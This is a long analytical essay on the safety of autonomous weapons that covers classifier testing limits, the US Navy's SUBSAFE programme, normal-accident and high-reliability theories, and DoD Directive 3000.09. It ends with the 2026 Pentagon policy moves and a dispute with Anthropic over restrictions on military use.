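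That leaves testing on images whose contents people already know, and the 3/p rule applies to these as well. A camera that takes 30 images a second will produce 3 million in 28 hours, but they may show only a few hundred different vehicles, in one place and in one day's weather. A classifier that recognises a bus in one frame will very likely recognise it in the next, so the number of independent trials is closer to the number of vehicles than the number of images.

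Labeling mistakes also make a classifier's error rate hard to measure. If the people who label the images make one mistake in 1,000, then 3 million images will have 3,000 wrong labels, and even a perfect classifier will seem to have made 3,000 errors. Someone has to check each of these apparent errors by hand before the test can support a claim of one error in a million.

An army can still discover that a classifier is poor by testing it on a few hundred varied images. It can also show that one is good enough for a narrow job, such as recognising warships on the open sea. But testing cannot show that a classifier will almost never mistake civilians for fighters, wherever it is used and whatever the enemy does.

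### Who checks the tests

Armed forces publish very little about how they test machine learning in weapons, and the United States now publishes less than before. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that the independent office that reviews new American weapons removed all its public reports from its website. The Pentagon says cuts to the office will save money, while critics expect them to lead to costly mistakes. A different Pentagon office, which has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022, had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

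An outsider cannot judge a claim about a weapon's error rate without knowing how many trials the weapon went through, where they took place and how many it failed. But missing reports and missing staff do not show that the weapons are unsafe, or even that nobody tests them properly.

Feynman found a similar wish to save money at NASA in 1986. Some managers had suggested cutting back tests of the shuttle's software, which had worked so well for so long that the tests seemed unnecessary. He advised against it because even a small change to one part of a program can cause errors in another. If NASA wanted to spend less on testing, he wrote, it should ask for fewer changes.

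## The US submarine safety programme and the case for well-run organisations

In August 2002, six months before it lost the space shuttle *Columbia*, NASA began comparing its safety practices with those of the US Navy's submarine force. At first the Navy did nearly all the explaining. Its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, had been running since 1963, and no submarine certified by the programme had ever sunk. Submarines are complex and tightly coupled, so this record is the best evidence that a well-run organisation can prevent the accidents Perrow called inevitable.

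### The loss of the Thresher

On 10 April 1963 USS Thresher, the Navy's most advanced nuclear submarine, sank during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people on board. Nobody knows exactly why, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction, in which a pipe joint failed and seawater flooded the engine room. The crew could not reach the equipment they needed to stop the flooding. Spray short-circuited the electrical panels, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew then tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air froze and blocked the pipes.

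The leak that began the Thresher accident was foreseeable, although the way it combined with a short circuit and a plug of ice looks like a normal accident. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. At its last overhaul the shipyard tested 145 of them, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the ship, and found 14 per cent substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the submarine's joints were substandard, but the Navy still sent it to sea.

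### What SUBSAFE certifies

The Navy set up SUBSAFE 54 days after the sinking. The programme covers only keeping water out of the submarine and getting the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. *Engineering a Safer World*, a book by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, argues that this narrow scope made the extra work acceptable.

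Within that scope, the Navy requires proof of every design, material, piece of work and test. It calls this proof "objective quality evidence", meaning a statement of fact that someone else can verify, such as a signed record of a weld. If the record is missing, the Navy will not certify the submarine, however good the weld. Estimates of the probability of failure do not count as evidence. According to NAVSEA, the Naval Sea Systems Command, which runs the programme, people can use the records to trace a metal back to the mine it came from.

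Three offices share authority in the US submarine safety programme. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, but can choose only among designs that an independent technical authority has approved. A separate safety office checks both. When the manager presents a submarine for certification, any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. At NASA, by contrast, programme managers had gained control over their own safety standards and weakened them under pressure from budgets and deadlines.

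The Navy carries out two kinds of audit. A certification audit examines one submarine's records and a sample of its equipment. A functional audit examines an organisation, such as a shipyard, a contractor or NAVSEA's own headquarters, to see whether its procedures can produce a safe submarine. A typical audit team has 20 to 30 people. About four-fifths of them come from other places that do SUBSAFE work, and they take what they learn back to their own jobs. Staff also attend annual training, where they hear a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

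Certification has to be kept up for the life of the submarine. Anyone who opens a certified system must record the work and sign for it. The NASA safety official Lloyd (2006) reports in *SUBSAFE* that the Navy added regular inspections after 1969, when it wanted to run USS Queenfish for an extra year between overhauls and inspectors found the submarine in surprisingly poor condition.

### Sixteen losses, then one

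Lloyd lists 16 American submarines, including Thresher, lost to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. (*Engineering a Safer World* counts 15 because it omits one of the two lost in 1942.) Since 1963, the Navy has lost only one submarine at sea, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men on board.

Scorpion had no SUBSAFE certificate. The Navy had shortened its overhaul and put off the required inspections to get it back to sea sooner. However, the cause of the loss is too uncertain for it to prove that SUBSAFE works. NAVSEA says the submarine sank for unknown reasons, and *Engineering a Safer World* says one of its own torpedoes probably exploded on board. Sullivan told Congress that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss.

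The average of one loss every three years also exaggerates the change. Thirteen of the 16 losses happened before 1945. In the 18 years from then until Thresher sank, the Navy lost three submarines, one every six years. Suppose the rate had stayed the same from 1945 to 2026, so that each of the four losses had a chance f of falling in the period before SUBSAFE, where f is 18.3/81.9, or about 0.22. The chance that at least three of the four would fall in that period is

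4f³(1 − f) + f⁴ ≈ 0.04

By this measure, luck is an unlikely explanation. But the Navy created SUBSAFE because Thresher sank, so the earlier period was bound to end with a loss. If we exclude Thresher, the probability that at least two of the other three losses would fall in that period by chance is about 13 per cent, which is much weaker evidence against luck.

Some of the old dangers would have receded even without SUBSAFE, because the submarines changed too. The US Navy lost two submarines between the Second World War and the loss of Thresher. USS Cochino sank after its batteries exploded, and USS Stickleback sank after colliding with another ship. Nuclear submarines depend less on batteries and spend less time on the surface.

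A collision in 2005 is better evidence for the programme than the count of losses. USS San Francisco ran head-on into an underwater mountain, which killed one sailor and wrecked the front of the submarine. The collision tested the two things that SUBSAFE certifies, the pressure hull and the emergency system for emptying the ballast tanks. The hull did not leak, the emergency system worked, and the submarine returned to port under its own power.

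In the mid-1980s standards were slipping, but the safety record did not show it because no submarine had sunk. Only the audits and some lesser breakdowns revealed the problem. The Navy's reviewers found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", and people were treating requirements as goals. The Navy responded by auditing organisations as well as submarines. But an audit of records works only if the records are honest. In 2021 a former metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, pleaded guilty to falsifying tests of steel for Navy submarines over many years.

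### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s researchers including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick began to study organisations that ran hazardous technology with very few accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. Their examples included aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), a critical review, lists four features that high-reliability researchers thought mattered. Leaders agree that safety is as important as performance. Staff learn from near misses and imagined accidents as well as real ones. People and equipment have backups; on an aircraft carrier, for example, at least three people check the setting of the cables that stop a landing aircraft. Authority moves to whoever is best placed to act.

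The last of these is a direct answer to Perrow, who thought that no organisation could be both centralised and decentralised. A carrier has a strict chain of command, but even its most junior sailor can call off a landing. Weick's explanation was that people with the same training will respond to a crisis as their commanders would want, without waiting for orders.

Dulac and colleagues reply that carriers and air traffic control are not in the dangerous corner of Perrow's chart. An aircraft that cannot land on a carrier can circle or divert, and Perrow had noted the slack in air traffic control. The researchers also watched carriers in peacetime, when flying could stop in bad weather with little consequence. They wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which is nearly the opposite of interactive complexity. A good record in such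 organisations does not show that Perrow was wrong about the systems that are in that corner.

The standard for calling an organisation highly reliable is also low. Roberts counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. The Patriot force of 2003 would meet this standard, because it could have shot down an aircraft on any of 41,000 sorties and did so on two.

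The junior sailor's authority is still a good model for weapons because he can stop a landing but cannot order one. He therefore needs to recognise danger but not to understand the whole operation. A force could let anyone in the control room, or any friendly pilot on the radio, stop a weapon from firing. The people who called for the Gettysburg to stop shooting may not have had that authority.

### Sagan and the bomber over Thule

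The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because few organisations had more discipline, money or reason to be careful. Sagan found many more near-accidents than outsiders had known of. He retold several in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with Kenneth Waltz, who thought new nuclear states would look after their weapons because it was in their interest.

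One of them began with a sensible precaution. The United States had a radar station at Thule in Greenland to detect Soviet missiles. If commanders lost contact with the station, they would not know whether a communications link had failed or the Soviet Union had destroyed the base. NORAD therefore installed sensors there to report a nuclear explosion. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, wanted its own warning. From 1961 it also kept a B-52 circling over the base so that the crew could see whether the station was still there. These bombers carried thermonuclear bombs because they belonged to a force that was always ready to attack.

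On 21 January 1968, a fire broke out on one of these flights. Someone had put foam cushions over a heating vent, and they caught fire after a pilot let in more hot air from the engines to warm the cabin. Smoke filled the cockpit and the power failed. Six of the seven men on board ejected safely, and the seventh died trying to bail out. The abandoned bomber turned around and crashed on the sea ice about 12 km from the base. The conventional explosives in its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion.

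If there had been a nuclear explosion at Thule, the sensors could have reported it, the radar station could have gone silent, and the bomber meant to show whether Thule had been attacked would have disappeared. All three sources would have seemed to confirm a Soviet attack, when the cause was a cushion that caught fire on the bomber. According to Sagan, nobody at the Pentagon or Strategic Air Command had imagined this. Civilian leaders ended the airborne alert in 1968 after several crashes, but Strategic Air Command still planned to fly armed bombers over Thule in future crises.

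The bombs' safety features worked, and commanders might have looked for other evidence before retaliating, so the danger was more remote than it may seem from the story. But the bomber is an example of how a backup can make a system more complex. It added a new way for the base to be destroyed and linked three warnings that were supposed to be independent.

### When another backup makes things worse

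Suppose that each safety device fails one time in 100, that the devices fail independently, and that each also has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing an accident itself. With n devices, the risk is roughly

0.01ⁿ + n × 0.00001

The risk is 12 in 100,000 with two devices, 3.1 with three and 4.0 with four, so the fourth device adds more risk than it removes. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general, because each extra backup prevents fewer accidents than the one before and adds as many new ways to fail.

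Real backups are worse than this, because they are rarely independent. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines on a flight from Miami in the 1980s, because mechanics had left the seals off all three oil plugs. People also behave differently when they have backups. Sagan argued that extra guards at a nuclear site could make it less secure, since any guard might be a threat, guards may leave the work to each other, and managers who feel protected may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security force and found support for two of these three effects. A simulation can show that these effects are possible but not how common they are.

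Sagan also doubted that organisations learn as well as high-reliability theory requires. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officers at a base in Montana rigged their missiles so they could launch them without outside authorisation. When investigators came, someone altered the evidence. Sagan argued that leaders prefer to blame operators, which gives operators good reason not to report mistakes. He also argued that a strong shared culture can make people hide problems to protect the organisation's reputation.

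Sagan's cases can also be read more optimistically, since none of these near misses led to an accidental nuclear explosion. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, a blog post, quotes his concession that the military performed "with more success than we should have reasonably expected". This history could reflect good luck or good defences, and we cannot tell which by counting near misses.

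### Objections to Perrow

The sociologist Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that Perrow's theory covers only a very small category of accidents, has poorly defined concepts and offers policymakers little. The vague definitions make the theory hard to test, because almost anyone can describe a system as complex after an accident.

Perrow agreed that system accidents were few, and he put Bhopal and Chernobyl down to avoidable mistakes. That makes it awkward for his defenders to argue that system accidents still matter because they include the worst ones. The complaint about definitions is also fair, as the uncertainty over the Jarrett's Phalanx suggests. Hopkins is less convincing on policy, because engineers can work to reduce complexity and coupling even though a government cannot use them to decide what to ban.

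Hopkins also objects to later versions of the theory, such as Sagan's, that add power and group interests, because he thinks they amount to a different theory. This objection has some merit. If accidents happen because officers protect their careers, a government might prevent some accidents by changing how it promotes officers. Sagan could answer that every large organisation has conflicts of interest, so such reforms will never remove the problem entirely.

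Leveson's objection is more constructive. Dulac and colleagues accept that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous, but say that Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Engineers can also use less dangerous materials, separate the parts of a system, or install interlocks that make a dangerous action impossible. These measures often make the system simpler. Engineers also do not have to foresee every cause of an accident to limit the harm. Lifeboats, for example, are useful whatever sinks the ship.

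They also distinguish safety from reliability. Investigators concluded that the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, crashed because its legs produced a stray signal as they unfolded. The software registered this as contact with the ground and shut off the engines. The legs and the software both worked as specified, so better or spare parts would not have saved the spacecraft.

Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control over the whole system, including its managers. Engineers start with the harm they want to avoid and work out what the system must never do. They then assign someone or something to enforce each limit, and make sure this controller has an accurate picture of the system and finds out when that picture is wrong. The loss of Lieutenant White's F/A-18 is easy to describe in these terms, because the tactical director had a false picture of what his order would do.

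The best reply on Perrow's behalf is that engineers must still think of the right limits, and that armed forces often want tight coupling because a faster weapon beats a slower one. Dulac and colleagues concede that simpler designs can reduce performance, and that engineers alone cannot decide how much risk is acceptable. *High reliability organizations* (2019), another blog post, notes that Leveson and Perrow discuss the same features of systems but differ in how confident they are that people can manage them. The disagreement is partly about whether organisations will choose safer designs, a question engineering cannot settle.

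*Engineering a Safer World* presents SUBSAFE as proof that accidents in complex systems are not inevitable. Assuming, as a rough guess, that about 80 certified submarines were in service on average, the fleet has run for about 5,000 submarine-years without a loss. By the rule of three, that excludes a loss rate above about 1 in 1,700 per submarine per year, with 95% confidence. This is consistent with Perrow's claim, which was only that the rate never falls to zero. But a navy deciding whether to keep its submarines needs to know whether the rate is low, and SUBSAFE's record helps to show that it is.

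### Decisions made years before the accident

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argued in *Machine Failing* that both schools begin studying a system too late. They look at how armed forces run it after delivery, when officials and contractors have already made most of the decisions that affect its safety. He cited a study of military aviation accidents that put 70 to 90 per cent of these decisions in the first stage of design.

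Ding blamed the "waterfall" method, in which developers settle the requirements, then design, build and test the software. Users try it only near the end, when changes are expensive. He thought this caused accidents because controls are confusing, nobody discovers how users will really operate the system, and faults that users do find stay in place. In 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The software's timing had drifted because the computer had run for so long without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but had given it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer that long.

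Ding tested the argument on four cases: the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns, a collision in 2017 and an airlift in 2021. He used process tracing, which means looking for evidence of each step between a supposed cause and its effect. Perrow's theory predicted interactions that nobody could have foreseen, high-reliability theory predicted badly trained operators, and Ding's own theory predicted known or foreseeable problems that had survived because users had too little say. His sources were declassified documents, old online discussions among computer safety specialists, and interviews with people who had built and tested the systems.

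His clearest case is the collision of 21 August 2017, when the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore and ten sailors died. The captain had put the navigation system into a backup mode that let people at several stations take over the steering, and the crew lost track of who controlled which propeller. They steered by touchscreen, and sailors told investigators that they regularly disabled the screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. The Navy later found that crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. It had not consulted its own specialists in control design.

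The captain had got used to the backup mode, which removed safeguards, partly because he did not understand some of the automatic functions. High-reliability researchers admire experienced operators who work around the rules, but here that habit made an accident more likely. The crew were also exhausted and poorly trained, so high-reliability theory explains part of this accident as well.

Ding's fourth case was a success. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, the US Air Force planned 2,627 flights with software from Kessel Run, its own development unit, which works with users throughout development. The software began to fail under the load, but the team fixed it within 12 hours with help from its users.

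The study makes a good case that users should be involved early, but it cannot show how much difference this makes. Ding picked three well-known accidents and one success, and did not count waterfall projects that worked or user-led projects that failed. The airlift lasted 17 days, and a mistake in a flight schedule is less dangerous than a mistake in a weapon. Ding acknowledged these limits and thought continuous updates might not suit nuclear command systems.

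His remedy also conflicts with SUBSAFE's. He wants developers to change software quickly in response to users, while SUBSAFE requires fixed requirements and fresh evidence after every change. A weapon's designers could do both by dividing the software. A small part would keep the weapon inside its permitted area, shut it down after a set time and stop it when ordered. This part would rarely change and would need the kind of evidence SUBSAFE requires, while the part that recognises targets could change every week.

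### Cheap drones and many armies

The submarine force has advantages that a drone manufacturer lacks. A submarine takes about five years to build, and in peacetime the Navy can keep one in port until it is safe. SUBSAFE involves some 40,000 people, many of whom have spent their careers on submarines. Designers and senior managers often join a new submarine's first trials, so bad work puts their own lives at risk. The people most at risk from a faulty attack drone are usually civilians or soldiers who had no part in making it.

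One advantage of mass production is that 100,000 drones can run identical software, which can be tested and documented once for all of them, whereas every weld on every submarine needs its own record. If doing this properly costs $20 million, it adds $200 to the price of each drone, which is affordable even for fairly cheap weapons. Time is harder to find, because an army that is losing ground to jamming will not wait six months for an audit. The Navy put off Scorpion's inspections under the pressure of the Cold War, even though its submarines were not under attack.

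Spreading good practice to many states will be harder still. Sagan expected new nuclear states to have more accidents than the old ones, partly because they had less money for safety devices, kept their programmes secret from critics at home, and were so close to their enemies that they would have little time to check a warning. UN inspectors thought Iraq's bomb design was so unstable that a rifle bullet might set it off. Much of this applies to states that build autonomous weapons in a hurry, and there will be many more such states than nuclear ones because drones don't require uranium.

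Richer states could share safety technology, but Sagan warned that this might encourage new nuclear states to keep larger arsenals on high alert. Safer drones could similarly encourage armies to use them more often. If an army halves its drones' error rate but uses them three times as often, it will make 50 per cent more mistaken attacks.

A wealthy military could therefore apply most of SUBSAFE's methods to a few expensive autonomous weapons in peacetime, and would have little excuse not to. For cheap drones in wartime, it could realistically keep only an independent office with the power to block a release and strict proof that the weapon will stop when it should. Many states will not do even that. Rules for weapons that spread widely should not depend on their users being as careful as submariners. This is a reason to build the limits on area and time into the weapon at the factory.

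## The US directive on autonomous weapons

The United States already requires limits of this kind in its main rule on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It does not ban any kind of autonomous weapon. Its purpose is "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. The Federation of American Scientists quoted the same wording from the 2012 version.

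Its drafters therefore expected some weapons to fail, as Scharre does. Scharre led the working group that drafted the original directive, and later published notes on the revised text (Scharre, 2023). The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It gives no figure for an acceptable level, so officials have to decide what is acceptable for each weapon.

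The 2023 version may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though it could have issued one without releasing it.

### What the directive requires

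| Requirement | What it involves | What it mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic testing | Trials against an enemy who adapts, and analysis of unexpected behaviour | Errors per exposure |
| Retesting | New tests after software changes, to check that safety features still work | Errors per exposure |
| Limits on time and area | The weapon completes its attacks within the time and place its commander intends | Exposures |
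| Stopping or asking | If the weapon cannot keep to those limits, it stops or asks its operator | Coupling and damage |
| Understandable controls | The display shows the weapon's status and what it will do by itself | Complexity |
| Training | Operators learn the weapon's limitations as well as its abilities | Complexity |
| Senior review | Three officials must approve the weapon before development and again before fielding | Any of these, if they insist on it |

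Testing lowers a weapon's error rate, within the statistical limits on detecting rare failures, but it does not make the weapon simpler or slower. The directive also calls for analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is the closest it comes to addressing Perrow's concerns, but testers can analyse only the behaviour that their tests produce.

After the first round of operational tests, the Pentagon's independent testing office decides how much retesting a change needs. A new operating state, such as an extra automatic mode, needs its own tests. A change in how the weapon moves from one state to another may require retesting the whole system. That rule addresses a hazard similar to the one that killed Lieutenant White, whose jet was hit when Patriot batteries went from standby to firing. But in his case commanders had created the hazard with a new procedure, without any change to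 the software. The directive requires periodic reviews of procedures and monitoring for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings, but it does not require a new test whenever a commander changes a standing order.

Before a weapon enters service, officials must also confirm that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. Fast correction limits the damage from a flaw that many weapons share. But it also lets one bad update reach the whole fleet in a few hours, so this requirement is in tension with the one for retesting.

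The limits on time and area are the most useful requirement for preventing accidents, because they reduce the number of wrong targets a weapon can encounter. Requiring the weapon to stop or ask the operator also loosens the coupling. But the limits depend on what the commander intends, so a 24-hour search of an entire country complies with the directive if the commander intends it.

Clear controls and good training give operators a truer picture of the weapon, though they do not make it simpler. The Patriot tactical director did not realise that his order would make the batteries fire, and the directive now requires a display to show which actions the system will take by itself.

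The senior review resembles the US submarine programme, in which three offices can each block approval. Before development, the reviewers are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The independent testing office advises the reviewers as part of a working group but has no vote, so its position is weaker than that of the Navy's safety office.

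A weapon needs a new review if its software, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. This is a sensible safeguard against people trusting a weapon because of its record under narrower limits.

### Exemptions and the waiver

Some weapons do not need the senior review, although the other requirements still apply to them:

- semi-autonomous weapons, including homing missiles fired at a target that a person has selected
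- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend drones and uncrewed boats
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment

The two exemptions for defensive weapons cover only weapons that target objects, not people. They would cover a Phalanx and probably a Patriot in automatic mode, even though Patriot's mistakes in 2003 are among the main reasons to worry about such weapons. The exemption for defending bases and crewed vehicles also extends to weapons located elsewhere and connected by a network, so there may be no crew beside the weapon to switch it off.

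Exempting short-range guns makes sense because they have narrow limits and must fire too soon for approval to be practical. But the directive exempts weapons by purpose, and defensive weapons can have long ranges. An exemption limited to weapons with a range of a few kilometres would still cover the Phalanx but not Patriot.

The directive also lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the reviewing officials may request the waiver, and the directive sets no time limit on it. Such a need is most likely in a war, when the weapon will also encounter the most friendly aircraft and civilians.

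According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defence act for fiscal 2026 includes a policy on autonomous weapons waivers. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, describes a provision requiring the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, stating the reason for it, the weapon it covers and how long it is expected to last. The details can be put in a classified annex, so the Pentagon could have granted waivers in 2026 without the public knowing.

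The reviews are also secret. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review in the directive's first seven years. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who would not discuss the review of any particular weapon. The lack of known reviews could mean that developers avoided proposing weapons that required review, that most weapons were exempt, or that the reviews were classified. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a dangerous weapon.

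### Reviewing the radar-hunting drone

Scharre's hypothetical drone, which searches for enemy radars for up to 24 hours and attacks several of them without human approval, would need the full review. It is not semi-autonomous, because its commander chooses only a type of target. The directive allows the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon to select a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank or radar does not count as a group. The defensive exemptions do not apply either, because nobody supervises the drone.

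Before development, the reviewers would ask whether the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define that phrase. The developers could argue that the commander exercises judgment by choosing the area, the time and the type of radar, and the reviewers could accept this.

The limits on time and area would be harder to satisfy. If the reviewers cut the proposed search area from 300 by 300 km to 30 by 30 km, and civilian radars are spread evenly, the drone would have a hundredth as many to hit by mistake. But if the enemy jams satellite navigation, the drone can no longer tell whether it is inside the area. The directive would require it to stop or get further input from an operator, and a drone without radio contact can only stop. This requirement rules out the version that "fails deadly", but it also gives the enemy an easy way to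 disable the drone.

The reviewers would also have to consider risks to anything that is not a target, and the possibility that the drone would start a war by attacking a radar during a crisis. They could limit their approval to use after fighting has begun, since the directive requires commanders to use weapons in line with their approval.

Before the military fielded the drone, the developers would need test results, trained operators, a completed legal review and a system for monitoring changes in the drone's surroundings. If the enemy then altered its radars every few weeks, the developers would have to keep changing the targeting software. Each substantial change would need a new senior review, so the Pentagon would be tempted to call the changes minor or use the waiver.

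A drone with a small search area and a short flight could probably pass review. The 24-hour version should fail, because its developers could hardly claim to have minimised the consequences of a failure. But the directive sets no maximum search area or flight time, so three officials under pressure in a war could still approve it.

Even for the restricted drone, the review does not clearly address the risk that many drones will make the same error. If each drone carries four missiles, one drone can make at most four wrong attacks, which the reviewers might accept. If the Air Force sends out 200 of them with the same software, a shared flaw could cause 800. The reviewers approve a type of weapon, and the directive does not require them to limit how many may be in the air at once.

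### Is ordinary safety engineering enough?

The directive relies on an older safety process that American weapons already go through. Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, requires engineers to list the ways a weapon could cause harm, rate each by severity and probability, and remove or reduce the most serious. They should change the design if they can, and use warnings and training only for the remaining risks. Software that acts without a person needs the most thorough checks.

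A weapons-safety engineer could reasonably argue that this is enough. Hitting the wrong target is a hazard like a bomb exploding on the aircraft carrying it, and engineers have long experience of making such hazards rare. The engineers also know the weapon better than three senior officials do, and a second review takes time. The Phalanx supports this argument, since it has a fairly good record and the directive exempts it from the senior review.

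However, the standard's top severity category begins at a single death, so a fault that could kill one person gets the same severity rating as one that could kill a thousand. This is a serious gap for weapons that share software. Engineers also can't rate the combinations of hazards that cause normal accidents, because nobody has listed them. Leveson has a good answer, that designers can limit harm without foreseeing its cause, but it requires someone to set the limit.

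The Patriot case shows a different weakness. Tests had revealed that the system misclassified objects, but nobody with enough authority acted on the results. Senior officials are useful here because they have the authority to act, even if they understand less about radar than the engineers.

### What normal accident theory would add

The most important addition would be a cap on the damage that one flaw could cause across a fleet. Let N be the number of weapons in the air with the same software, m the number of missiles each carries, r the rate at which each can attack, and t the time people need to stop them all. The worst case must stay within a limit D:

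N × min(m, r × t) ≤ D

Suppose the government sets the cap, D, at 20 wrong attacks. If nobody can recall the drones, each counts as four attacks, one for each missile it carries, and the Air Force may have only five in the air. If controllers can stop them all within half an hour, and each attacks once every 15 minutes, each counts as two attacks and the Air Force may send ten. The Air Force can therefore use more drones if people can stop them. The cap would also weaken the Air Force, since ten drones may be too few against strong air defences. A government at war would want to raise D, but it would at least have to decide how many wrong attacks it was willing to risk.

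The Air Force could fly more drones at once if they ran different programs and the cap applied to each program separately. But independently written programs often share mistakes, so a careful regulator would allow fewer than twice as many drones with two programs as with one.

The directive reviews weapons one at a time, but the accidents with Patriot and the Gettysburg involved several systems and units. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. This would fit Perrow's theory, because reviewers would have to examine the connections between the parts. But it would also make the review much larger, and the connections may change with every operation.

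Requiring militaries to report near misses would help them learn before anyone dies. If a weapon made one wrong attack in 1,000 flights and had 30 near misses for each wrong attack, it would have a 10 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target in its first 100 flights, but a 95 per cent chance of at least one near miss. Someone also has to sort the reports, because the warning that could have prevented the Three Mile Island accident was one of thousands.

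The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and would write the directive's review into law (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Weapons would have to keep records of how they selected targets. Those records matter because an autonomous weapon can have a near miss that no person notices. A single-use drone would need to transmit its records before it explodes, which is difficult when its signals are jammed.

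A House draft also proposes incident reporting. According to *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, a summary from the law firm Wiley, it would cover events in which an AI system causes unintended harm or "could foreseeably" do so. The foreseeability test is too narrow for normal accidents, which begin with small oddities that nobody expects to be dangerous. The definition also covers operating outside approved limits and performing much worse than usual, which would catch some of these oddities. Congress had not passed a final bill by early December 2026.

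The directive has no procedure for investigating accidents, and the armed forces usually investigate their own. Central Command blamed the loss of the Tornado on the aircraft's IFF, while the British inquiry also found fault with Patriot. An investigator independent of the force that bought or used the weapon is more likely to look beyond the equipment or operator nearest to the accident. Much of the evidence would be secret, but investigators with security clearances could still publish a summary.

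### The Autonomous Warfare Command

In 2026 the Pentagon was mainly trying to field autonomous weapons faster. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. An internal memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to choose a commander by 7 January and is seeking new powers from Congress, including over weapons buying. If Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate existing powers as necessary, according to the memo.

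The command's official mission is to build cheap uncrewed weapons rapidly and in large numbers, and to adapt them quickly. It does not mention preventing accidents. A single command could still improve safety by collecting reports of near misses from every service. The memo also calls for new career fields in robotics, which might produce the experienced operators that Hawley found missing from Patriot crews. But a single command would also push the services towards common drones and software, so one flaw could affect more drones. And if the same headquarters both buys the weapons and uses them, it will have little reason to delay one over a safety concern, which is why SUBSAFE separated those responsibilities.

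The Pentagon's independent testing office is best placed to resist this pressure. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, while the Senate committee wants to make it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected.

Hegseth also wants faster approval of weapons that shoot down drones, as Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026). Many of these weapons, if autonomous, would already be exempt from the senior review, and they operate where friendly drones and aircraft also fly. In June the Democratic senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it was balancing rapid adoption against the danger that enemies would manipulate such systems into killing friendly troops or civilians.

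The presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. A new directive could satisfy the memorandum by tightening the tests or by loosening the review.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The memorandum followed a dispute over whether a supplier may restrict how the military uses its AI. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that suppliers allow the military to put their models to "any lawful use". Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

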